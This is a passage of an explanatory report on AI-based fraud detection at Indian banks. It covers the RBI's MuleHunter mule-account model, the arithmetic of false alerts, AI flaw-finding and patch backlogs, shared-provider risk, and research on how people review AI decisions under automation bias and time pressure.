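The finished model might give the shop assistant's account a score of 0.82. MuleHunter's score is the estimated probability that an account is a mule, according to the RBI's *Annual Report* (2026). If the scores are accurate, about 82 of every 100 accounts that score 0.82 should turn out to be mules. Because mules are so rare, engineers often train models on data with a much higher share of them than a bank really has. The scores will be too high unless the engineers correct for this.

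The bank raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would flag the shop assistant's account, but with 0.9 it would not. The better threshold depends on how much the bank minds missing a theft compared with troubling an innocent customer, so the bank cannot choose one from the data alone.

The RBI leaves the last step, acting on a suspected account, to each bank, which is supposed to make further checks before deciding what to do. In September 2026 the RBI proposed a more uniform procedure. A bank could immediately hold money linked to suspected fraud, and the customer would have 20 days to explain the transactions, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). A hold could last up to 60 days, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts*.

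The RBI issued a time-bound procedure for payments banks on 27 November, to apply from July 2027, according to webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026). Mistakes could be expensive for customers. Under the September draft, for example, a shopkeeper who unknowingly sold a phone to a thief could lose the use of that money for weeks.

### Why most alerts are false

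Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the legitimate payments. The model finds 900 frauds but also flags 49,995 legitimate payments, so fewer than 2 per cent of its roughly 50,900 alerts are real.

The share of alerts that are real is pc / (pc + (1 − p)w), where p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, c is the share of frauds caught, and w is the share of legitimate payments wrongly flagged. Because p is only 0.0001 in this example, w matters much more than c. Catching every fraud would raise the share of real alerts from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, while halving w would raise it to 3.5 per cent.

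A stricter threshold reduces w, but it also misses more fraud. The stricter settings in this table are invented, like the rest of the example, but they show the usual pattern:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 900 | 100 | 49,995 | 1.8% |
| Stricter | 700 | 300 | About 5,000 | 12% |
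| Strictest | 500 | 500 | About 1,000 | 33% |

Even at the strictest setting, two out of three alerts concern innocent customers.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each type of mistake. If the average fraud is ₹20,000, moving from the original threshold to the stricter one would let through 200 more frauds, worth ₹40 lakh in total, but avoid false alerts on about 45,000 legitimate payments. The stricter threshold would be better if each false alert cost the bank and its customer more than about ₹89, which ten minutes of an employee's time plus the customer's annoyance could easily exceed.

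That calculation assumes the bank would have stopped every fraud it flagged, which is optimistic when a payment takes seconds. It also treats all frauds as the same size, but if one of the 200 extra frauds were a transfer of ₹1 crore, it would cost more than the other 199 together. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) argues that American banks should judge a model by how much fraudulent money it flags on each payment system, since staff can investigate only a limited number of payments before the money leaves.

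A bank can also use more than one threshold. It could block the payments with the highest scores, delay those in the middle and let the rest through. A ten-minute delay is much less annoying than a frozen account, so the bank can accept more false positives in the middle group. Better features and labels can let the bank catch more fraud without flagging more innocent people.

### MuleHunter's results

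The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank, developed MuleHunter to replace the fixed rules that banks had been using to detect mule accounts. According to RBIH's *MuleHunter.ai*, those rules produced many false positives and took too long, which left many mule accounts undetected. For example, a rule that flags any account receiving more than ₹2 lakh in a day would flag a newly married couple depositing wedding gifts but miss a mule account that receives ₹1.9 lakh.

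Shaktikanta Das, then the RBI's governor, announced MuleHunter in a monetary policy statement on 6 December 2024, according to Informist. Five banks were using it in August 2025: AU Small Finance Bank and the state-owned Bank of Baroda, Bank of India, Canara Bank and Punjab National Bank. MediaNama (2025) put the number at 15 or more, but it seems to have counted banks that were still preparing, since Moneycontrol and Asia Insurance Post both reported that five banks were using it and at least 15 more would follow.

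By 10 December 2025, 23 banks had adopted MuleHunter, and by 31 March 2026 the number was 26, with four more setting it up. Adoption had slowed. Price was probably not the obstacle, because RBIH was giving MuleHunter to banks free "for now" in 2025, but a bank still needs to connect its data and find staff to check the accounts the model flags. In April the head of the finance ministry's financial services department asked banks to adopt it as soon as possible, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026). The RBI discussed wider use with bank chiefs in July, according to IBTimes India's *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026).

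#### Who measured the results

Malhotra gave the best-known figure in 2025, when he told students in Delhi that MuleHunter was finding about 20,000 mule accounts a month and had a "good success rate" (Free Press Journal, *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month*). It is not clear whether the banks had confirmed that these accounts were mules or the model had only flagged them.

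I4C had identified 2.737 million mule accounts by July 2026, according to ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026). At 20,000 a month, MuleHunter would take more than 11 years to find that many. It probably finds more each month now, because more banks have joined since Malhotra spoke. The two counts may also overlap. Still, MuleHunter appears to have found a fairly small share of the mule accounts.

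An RBI official said in August 2025 that Canara Bank had reached 95 per cent accuracy in detecting mule accounts, according to Moneycontrol. He did not explain how the bank measured accuracy, and the word can mean very different things:

- It could mean the share of all accounts that the model classified correctly. That would be a terrible result. Fewer than 0.0035 per cent of the cases in Ashoka University's project were true positives, so at that rate a program that called every account legitimate would be more than 99.99 per cent accurate.
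- It could mean that 95 of every 100 flagged accounts were mules. That would be excellent for innocent customers, though the model might still miss most mules.
- It could mean that the model found 95 of every 100 known mules, which would reveal nothing about how many innocent customers it also flagged.

RBIH describes the model as more accurate and faster than typical fixed rules but gives no figures. Informist reported that Swaminathan has called the pilot extremely successful. These claims may well be true, but they are not independent, because they come from the organisation that built the model and wants banks to use it.

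MediaNama sought better data through a request under India's Right to Information Act, but the RBI refused to say how many mule accounts banks had identified or acted on through MuleHunter. It argued that it held the information in confidence for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests. That is a reasonable objection to publishing each bank's results but a weak one to publishing a national total, especially as Malhotra had already given a monthly figure in public.

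Reported digital payment frauds fell to 293 cases worth ₹29 crore in 2025–26, according to Outlook Business' *Bank frauds down 57% to 10,114 cases but up 46%*. Nobody has shown that AI caused the fall. The figure also cannot cover most of the fraud that ordinary customers suffer, because the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) has found millions of mule accounts.

A convincing test would be fairly simple. Several banks could run MuleHunter and their old rules on the same accounts for six months, and investigate every account that either flagged along with a random sample of the rest. They could then publish how many mules each found and missed, and how many innocent customers each flagged.

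#### What MuleHunter would miss

MuleHunter looks for accounts that receive stolen money, so it does not stop an intruder from sending it. AU Small Finance Bank was one of the first five users, but money was still stolen from Niyogin's account there in October. The theft does not show that the model failed, because the receiving accounts may have been at other banks.

The theft from Central Bank of India shows why coverage matters. The money went to accounts at 36 banks. MuleHunter was in use at 26 banks at the March count, and more may have joined by October. If none had, at least ten of the receiving banks did not have it, and the thieves could have chosen banks without it on purpose.

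### Working systems and plans

Malhotra has argued that "AI and AI alone" can help limit AI-enabled fraud, but several AI defences that officials talk about are not yet in use.

| System | What it is for | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuleHunter | Scoring accounts | In use at 26 banks, March 2026 |
| Suspect registry | Warning banks about suspects that other banks have found | Pilot with seven banks, March 2026 |
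| Real-time payment scoring | Scoring each payment before it goes through | Tested but not live, June 2026 |
| RBI website monitoring | Detecting unusual traffic | In use, March 2026 |
| SBI's AI against AI threats | Defending the bank | Under development, November 2026 |

The registry and the payment scoring are two phases of the Digital Payment Intelligence Platform (DPIP). K Satyanarayana Raju, who heads the company that will run it, described the plan to Saha (2026), in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*. The platform would rate both the payer and the recipient as low, medium or high risk. Under a policy its board approves, a bank could let low-risk payments through at once, delay medium-risk ones and check high-risk ones further.

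Raju said in June that testing of the payment scoring was over and that his company was acquiring the technology. The RBI's report, published a week earlier, described the model as yet to be developed. For the registry, the RBI gave a figure of seven banks in March, while Raju gave six.

DPIP could help because a bank usually knows little about accounts at other banks. When a customer sends ₹80,000 to a stranger, the customer's bank can't easily tell whether the stranger is a landlord or a mule. If three other banks have already reported the stranger, the customer's bank could hold the payment. But the platform would be less useful against thefts like those in October, where the payment instructions appeared to come from a genuine firm. The payer would look low-risk, so only the receiving accounts could raise the risk score.

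The RBI already uses AI to monitor its own website, though the only published result is the blocked attempts discussed earlier. According to Chaubey, the AI also tries to trace where threats come from. Broader uses, such as processing transactions and answering customers, were still being explored in March.

SBI's chairman, Challa Sreenivasulu Setty, was asked about cyber threats on 3 November, 13 days after the bank disclosed its data leak. He said SBI was "working on how AI can be adopted to fight the AI threats", according to IANS's *SBI working on AI-led defences against emerging cyber threats* (2026). He did not name a system or give a date. SBI may use AI widely for ordinary fraud detection, but his statement is evidence only of a plan to use it against AI threats.

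### Finding software flaws

Banks can also benefit from AI that finds software flaws before criminals do. It reads a program's code and looks for places where unusual input could cause trouble. For example, a transfer page might check that the amount is a number but not that it is positive. The AI could try to send minus ₹5,000 through a test copy of the page and see whether the sender's balance goes up. If it does, the flaw is real, and the AI can report it and often suggest a fix.

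The software's maintainers then have to confirm the report, fix the code without breaking anything else, and release a patch, which every bank that uses the software has to test and install. A company with enough computers can run a thousand searches at once, but an open-source library may have only two maintainers, and a bank may allow changes to its payment system only on certain nights.

Glasswing, Anthropic's project for finding flaws in widely used software with AI, already has a large backlog of flaws not marked as fixed. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that the company had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so only about 4 per cent of the 5,083 were marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, since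 some reports may have been very recent and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

Big software companies can move much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft bundles many fixes together, so a bank does not have to install 1,400 separate patches. But the bank still has to check that the bundles do not break its own programs, and a single bad fix may force it to delay hundreds of useful ones.

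Attackers exploit only a small share of known security flaws. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. A bank can therefore first fix the flaws that attackers are already using or that affect internet-facing systems, and leave many others for later.

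Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4 per cent, the number exploited doubles when the total doubles. A bank also does not know in advance which flaws those will be.

Finding software flaws faster mostly helps banks that patch quickly. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. A bank that takes two days to patch will usually be safer because someone found the flaw, but one that takes two months may be worse off, at least for those two months, than if nobody had found it.

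#### Old software and vendors' software

A bank can use AI to search for flaws in programs it wrote itself, then repair what it finds. If a vendor owns the program, the bank may have no access to the code, and its contract may forbid reverse-engineering. The bank then has to report a suspected flaw to the vendor and wait for a fix.

Old software that its vendor no longer supports may never get a patch. The bank can put the system on a separate network, block the features it doesn't need and watch it more closely, but must eventually replace the system. Finding more flaws can still help persuade a board to pay for the replacement, but the bank must then keep each flaw secret for years.

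Banks are also limited by how many software updates they can test. A small bank that can test 20 updates a week but receives 25 will have 260 waiting after a year, even if nobody makes a mistake. Another tool for finding flaws would make the queue longer. The bank would probably gain more from AI that tests updates, or from having fewer programs to update.

The RBI does not accept a vendor's delay as an excuse. Swaminathan repeated on 15 October that lenders stay accountable for what they outsource, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Deputy Governor Says Growth Requires Stronger Financial Controls* (2026). He had earlier urged banks to understand their outsourced systems and not rely solely on vendors' assurances, as The Mainstream's *RBI warns banks against over relying on third party technology providers* reported. That accountability gives banks a reason to demand patching deadlines in their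 contracts. But a small co-operative bank may have little power to get them from a large vendor, and switching vendors could take years.

### Depending on the same few providers

Many banks buy their AI and computing from the same companies. Jain (2026) warned in *Emerging Technologies in Finance* on 9 September that a failure at one cloud, technology or AI-model provider could spread disruption across the financial system (reported in ThePrint's *RBI sees common technology providers as financial stability risk*, 2026).

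Jain also said that these providers often use overlapping data and similar infrastructure, according to JRJ (2026), a Chinese financial news site. A bank that buys from two companies may be less protected than it thinks, since both could be renting computers from the same cloud provider. Jain added that errors may be harder to contain because automated systems work so fast. JRJ also reported him as saying that institutions that outsource computing still bear the consequences.

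An outage is the simplest case. Suppose the bank in the earlier example handles its 10 million payments in a day and sends each one to a provider's fraud model. If the provider fails for an hour, about 417,000 payments arrive without a score. The bank can let them all through, including about 42 frauds, or block them all and leave hundreds of thousands of customers unable to pay. A simple set of rules on the bank's own computers would be a sensible backup, even though it would catch less fraud than the model, because the bank would only need it for an hour.

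Banks that use the same model can share its mistakes, which are harder to notice than an outage. For example, stolen money might have to pass through accounts at two banks, each with a model that misses 10 per cent of mule accounts. If the models make mistakes independently, the thief gets past both about 1 per cent of the time. If both banks use the same model with the same data and threshold, a pattern that evades detection at one will probably evade it at the other, so the figure could be close to 10 per cent. This applies to both MuleHunter and commercial products. A criminal who learned how to get a low score at one bank could try the same method at 25 others.

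The main argument for sharing is that small banks cannot build such defences alone. A shortage of examples may be a bigger problem for them than a shortage of money. If the 0.0035 per cent rate from Ashoka University's project roughly holds at other banks, a bank with 2 million accounts would have at most about 70 known mules to learn from, compared with 3,500 at a bank with 100 million accounts. Seventy examples are very few for learning 19 patterns of behaviour. A small bank that refused to share would avoid being affected by other banks' mistakes, but it would probably make many more itself.

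Buying the same tools as large banks does not guarantee good results. PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026) reports that regional banks, community banks and credit unions in an American survey had adopted similar kinds of fraud technology, including AI, but their losses remained uneven. Differences in customers, thresholds and staff could contribute.

Small banks therefore have good reason to share data and models, but they can still keep parts of their defence separate. A bank could use MuleHunter's scores while setting its own threshold, adding rules based on what it knows about local customers, and limiting how much money can leave an account in a day. The daily limit is especially valuable because it restricts losses even when every model misses the fraud.

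## Studies of people checking AI decisions

When a model flags a payment, the bank still has to decide whether to let it through. Jain said that human judgement remains essential, but that doesn't settle which decisions a person should make, or whether the person would make them better than the model. Researchers have compared people with AI on loans, medical images and security alerts. People sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it worse, often depending on whether they had information that the AI lacked.

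### Approval, interruption and audit

A bank can put a person in charge of an AI system in at least three ways:

- Approval before an action: a model holds a transfer of ₹4 lakh to a new payee, and the money leaves only if an employee releases it.
- Monitoring with the power to interrupt: an AI agent updates the bank's servers without asking, while an analyst watches. When one server starts copying customer records, the analyst isolates it from the network.
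- Review afterwards: an auditor reopens 200 alerts that the model closed last week and checks whether any of them was fraud.

Only approval can stop the AI's first mistake, but every case has to wait for a person. Monitoring doesn't slow ordinary work, though some damage may happen before the analyst notices. An audit rarely gets money back, but it can cover cases nobody else looks at, such as frauds the model let through, which an employee who releases held payments never sees.

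The override in the RBI's April advisory is closest to monitoring. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement for bank loans, in which a loan officer makes the final decision and can also pause the model if it seems systematically biased. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias. The RBI's draft guidance also mentions automation bias, but naming the problem in a rule does not show banks how large it is.

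### Loan officers who improved on the AI

The best evidence that people can add something to AI decisions comes from lending. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommended whether to approve each loan and on what terms. An officer then met the borrower online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

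The researchers calculated the profit on 18,490 loans from 2024 and compared it with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9 per cent more than the 12,109 yuan estimated for the AI's terms, but the officers did worse than the AI on about 43 per cent of the loans.

The officers added more when they used information that was hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments or why the borrower had been sued. They added less during the busiest hours, around national holidays and when the borrower came from the officer's home town. The company assigned applications at random, so officers could not pick the easy ones.

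The gain is less certain than one might expect from the number of loans, because nobody can observe what would have happened on the AI's terms. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on those terms. The officers also approved larger loans than the AI recommended, averaging 161,846 yuan rather than 126,947, which accounted for most of the difference in profit. The company therefore risked more of its money to earn the extra profit.

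In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a field experiment. Evaluators assessed loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of overrides. Evaluators did best when they disagreed because the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other, but too much disagreement made the decisions worse. Seeing the reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers without a significant rise in approved loans that later defaulted.

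A fraud analyst usually has less time and information than these loan officers had. The Chinese officers could question the borrower for half an hour, while an analyst may have five minutes and the same transaction data the model has already used. The lending studies are good evidence that people help when they have time and extra information, but not that a quick second look at a fraud score would help as much.

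### When people follow bad advice or ignore good advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives an example of automation bias making decisions worse. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the figure was above or below 25 per cent. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, the expert switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

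The advice therefore left nine more wrong answers than before. A difference of nine could easily be chance, but the 38 correct answers that people abandoned are the kind of harm expected from automation bias. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A bank analyst would make the same mistake by correctly recognising a payment as a wedding gift but blocking it because the model scored it 0.93.

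The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If a bank lets analysts accept a model's decision with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it, it is probably encouraging them to accept mistakes.

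People can also ignore good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both.

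The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate. These participants still followed it as readily as the others followed the fair AI, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. But participants followed both systems so rarely that they earned no more than people without AI, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The result is worrying for banks because the people making the final decisions didn't block the biased advice or make full use of the accurate advice.

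A human reviewer may remove a correct warning. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tested investment advice and found that human advisers endorsed 13 to 14 per cent of the high-risk cases, while AI models endorsed almost none. The human advisers also suppressed fraud warnings more often. Advising an investor is a different task from checking a payment, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer is more cautious than an AI model.

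Automation bias may be weaker among bank staff than among volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. But an analyst who has to clear 96 alerts in a shift, one every five minutes, may start to rush as an online worker paid to finish quickly would.

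#### An AI assistant for security alerts

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied a task closer to bank security. Six analysts at a large university's security operations centre used an AI assistant on 108 real alerts between April and July 2026. The assistant searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report, but it could not change any system, and the analyst decided how to close each alert.

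Analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text on 98 alerts but agreed with its verdict on only 72. The difference came partly from local knowledge. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same tunnelling service. It looked suspicious in each alert, but the analysts knew it was ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

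The researchers estimated that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 per cent of their time, based on the analysts' own reports of how long manual work takes. They did not measure accuracy, because nobody independently rechecked the alerts. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant. The study is therefore better evidence that analysts will disagree with an AI than that they are right when they disagree.

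Before filing their reports on 26 alerts, analysts deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain. An auditor reading one of these files six months later would see a confident conclusion and have little reason to reopen the case.

### The reviewing load

The bank in the earlier example got about 50,900 alerts from 10 million payments, and 900 of those alerts were real frauds. If an employee spends five minutes on each alert, the work takes about 4,240 hours, or 530 eight-hour shifts. A bank that handles 10 million payments a day would need about 530 people reviewing alerts every day, while one that handles 10 million a month would need about 18.

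Five minutes per alert may be too low. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, which means about 255 alerts a day need 12 to 14 analysts. At 20 minutes each, the bank's 50,900 alerts would take more than 2,100 eight-hour shifts.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they uphold 80 per cent of the true alerts, they stop 720 of the 900 detected frauds and release the other 180. But they also clear most of the nearly 50,000 legitimate payments that were blocked. If they wrongly keep 2 per cent of those blocked, that is about 1,000 payments.

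The bank can change both figures by choosing which alerts people see. The three thresholds in the earlier example divide the alerts into groups:

- High scores: 1,500 alerts, including 500 frauds
- Medium scores: 4,200 alerts, including 200 frauds
- Low scores: about 45,200 alerts, including 200 frauds

The bank could block high-scoring payments automatically, have people review the medium-scoring ones and let the low-scoring ones through. It could also have people review the largest tenth of the low-scoring payments, because a mistake there would cost more. In the table, this tenth is assumed to contain a tenth of the frauds among low-scoring payments.

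| What people review | Shifts | Frauds stopped | Innocent payments blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every alert | 530 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Medium and low scores | 515 | 820 | 1,980 |
| Medium scores only | 44 | 660 | 1,080 |
| Medium scores and the largest low-scoring payments | 91 | 676 | 1,170 |

Reviewing only medium-scoring payments cuts the work by more than 90 per cent and stops only 60 fewer frauds than reviewing everything. Adding the largest low-scoring payments takes another 47 shifts and stops 16 more frauds. The extra work could still be worthwhile if those frauds averaged ₹2 lakh, because the bank would prevent ₹32 lakh of theft, or about ₹68,000 per extra shift.

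The second row stops the most fraud because reviewers cannot mistakenly release the 500 frauds with high scores. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, found the same effect in a simulation of security alerts. When people reviewed 12 per cent of the alerts, the system detected 97.1 per cent of attacks. When they reviewed all of them, detection fell to 88.5 per cent, while the false alarm rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent. The simulation uses illustrative numbers and assumes that an automatic response always works, so it probably overstates how well automation performs.

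A better model also reduces analysts' workload. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding mule accounts that ran for a month with three full-time analysts. The share of useful alerts was 89 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the older rules. The test was short and the team small, but analysts have more time for difficult cases if the system sends them fewer useless alerts.

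### Attacks that move faster than approval

The strongest objection to human approval is that it is slow. An instant payment settles in seconds, so a reviewer who needs five minutes can't approve it first unless the bank delays it. In the VK Venture theft, the thieves made 57 transfers in 94 minutes. At five minutes each, one employee would have needed four hours and 45 minutes to review them.

Brazil has more experience with this problem than most countries. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for Pix, the country's instant payment system, which settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In one case, the first mule accounts forwarded stolen money two to four minutes after receiving it, and the thieves moved R$863,000 through four layers of transfers in under five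 hours. Brazil's recovery scheme returned only 9 per cent of the value of accepted fraud claims in 2025.

The objection rules out a plan in which people approve every payment, but it is much weaker against one in which people set the rules beforehand and software applies them immediately. A bank could agree in advance to hold any payment that scores above a threshold, stop a firm's transfers when they exceed its daily limit, and isolate an office computer that starts contacting hundreds of servers. Employees would then deal with the cases the software had stopped.

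Under the Brazilian rules, as Zeimarani and colleagues model them, a held payment goes through if nobody reviews it in time. If VK Venture's bank had held all 57 transfers for 30 minutes each, with one reviewer on duty, the reviewer could have finished at most 24 before the last hold ran out, and the other 33 would have gone through. A sensible reviewer would have noticed after the first few that all the transfers came from the same firm, and blocked the rest together. The bank would benefit most from a reviewer who could stop the whole account instead of approving transfers separately.

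Zeimarani and colleagues also simulated a shortage of reviewers. With a team of six, one fixed set of rules stopped 57 per cent of the stolen value before settlement. With a team of three, 77 per cent of alerts expired unreviewed and the same rules stopped 24 per cent of the value. A different rule, which sent people fewer alerts when the queue was long, stopped 40 per cent with the small team. Matching shifts to the busiest hours cut the share of alerts that expired from 52 to 2 per cent without adding working hours. The simulation assumes values for review time and analysts' accuracy, so its results are not forecasts for a real bank.

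Network attacks can leave staff more time, as AISI's December test showed, so they could reasonably investigate before shutting down an important server. The bank needs automatic action more for the step that moves money or copies records.

#### What customers pay for speed

All of these automatic measures affect innocent people. In the earlier example, blocking payments with high scores would stop about 1,000 legitimate ones, and one of them might be a deposit that a hospital wants before it admits a patient. If every affected customer asked for a review, five-minute reviews would take about 83 hours, or just over ten shifts. A bank that adopts automatic holds without budgeting for those shifts leaves its customers to deal with the blocked payments.

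Pix caps transfers from individuals' accounts at R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the customer has raised the limit. The cap makes it harder to rob someone at night, but it may also prevent a customer from paying for an emergency at 11 p.m.

Isolating the wrong server can affect far more people than a mistaken hold, because every payment that depends on that server fails or is delayed. Reviewing decisions afterwards delays nobody, but by then the money has usually gone.

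A sensible compromise is to automate actions that the bank can easily undo. A 30-minute hold on one transfer usually does little harm if the payment is legitimate. Closing an account, or freezing it for weeks as the RBI's September draft would allow, can leave a family without money for rent. A person should review the evidence before the bank turns a short hold into a long one.

### The shortage of security staff

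Indian financial firms are finding it hard to hire the people these arrangements need. Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reported on 23 November that firms were likely to hire more chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting a firm's systems and data. The RBI was asking firms during routine audits whether they had one. An executive at a payment company said the RBI was also asking whether firms could use AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks.

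The report relies mostly on unnamed executives and gives no count of vacancies, so the size of the rush is unclear. A banker told Business Standard that India has too few experienced security chiefs for the hundreds of banks and non-bank lenders that need them. Small firms may struggle most, because they have to find someone who is both qualified and willing to work for a small firm.

State Bank of India was advertising six senior posts in AI, analytics, governance and architecture, paying up to ₹1.6 crore a year. One covered AI governance and compliance, but none was for a security chief. The advertisements are evidence of competition for related skills, and few small lenders could match that salary.

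The shortage extends beyond India. Fortinet, which sells security products, surveyed 2,750 IT and security decision-makers in 32 locations, and 51 per cent of organisations said senior-level skills were their biggest need. In the Asia-Pacific region, 66 per cent of respondents had difficulty finding security candidates with AI experience. Fortinet benefits from concern about the shortage, but its findings fit what the Indian executives described.

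A newly hired security chief can decide which alerts people should see, fix the thresholds and argue for a bigger budget, but someone still has to work the 44 or 530 shifts to clear the queue of alerts. A small bank might do better to share a night-time monitoring team with other banks than to compete for an executive it can't afford. It would still need at least one employee who could question the shared team's decisions.

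### What makes oversight real

An overseer needs the authority to override the system. A night analyst who must wake three managers before stopping a transfer can only watch the money leave in the meantime. The bank should write down which accounts and servers the analyst can block alone, and should not punish a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the safest choice for the analyst's career will be to always follow the model's recommendations.

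Customers may not be able to tell whether the person checking an AI's decision has any real power. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a large German savings bank in which customers received investment advice either from an AI or from a banker who had seen the AI's advice and had the final say. The bankers' advice was no worse on average, and customers were better off because they followed it more than the AI's. The researchers attributed the extra trust mainly to the emotional appeal of a human adviser, not to a belief that the advice was better. A bank could therefore win customers' trust by putting an employee's name on decisions the employee had barely read.

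Time matters because tired people make worse decisions. In July 2024 the Chinese lender started judging its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Chen and colleagues also found that after this change, the officers' use of extra information added more value, but their fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage. A bank that starts grading its fraud reviewers on accuracy should probably reduce their quotas at the same time.

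Training may help, although the evidence is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on an easy identification task. Their odds of doing so were about 61 per cent lower, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The two groups could differ in many other ways, so training may not be the reason. Bank staff would also need practice on the mistakes their own model makes.

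Independent information probably helps reviewers most. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that reviewers at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. An explanation alone may not be enough, because it comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. In *Credit where credit is due*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers and found that the explanations' effect depended on the type of error.

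For a suspicious payment, a reviewer could get independent information by calling the customer on a known number. The bank could also ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the model's score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice first. If recording an opinion added one minute to each of the 4,200 medium-scoring alerts, it would take about nine extra shifts.

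A bank has to measure how often its reviewers are wrong. It can slip 100 past cases of known fraud into their queue and count how many they confirm as fraud. If they confirm 80, the true rate at which they confirm fraud is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. The bank should also check whether the reviewers' overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce.

The payments that nobody reviews are harder to check. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts audits of automated decisions as part of the human workload, and a bank should do the same. Auditing a random 1 per cent of the 45,200 low-scoring alerts would take about 38 hours and find about two frauds, if the auditors missed none. Two is too few to tell whether the model is letting through 200 frauds or 400. The bank would have to combine many such audits, or examine a much larger sample, to be confident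 that those alerts did not need human review.
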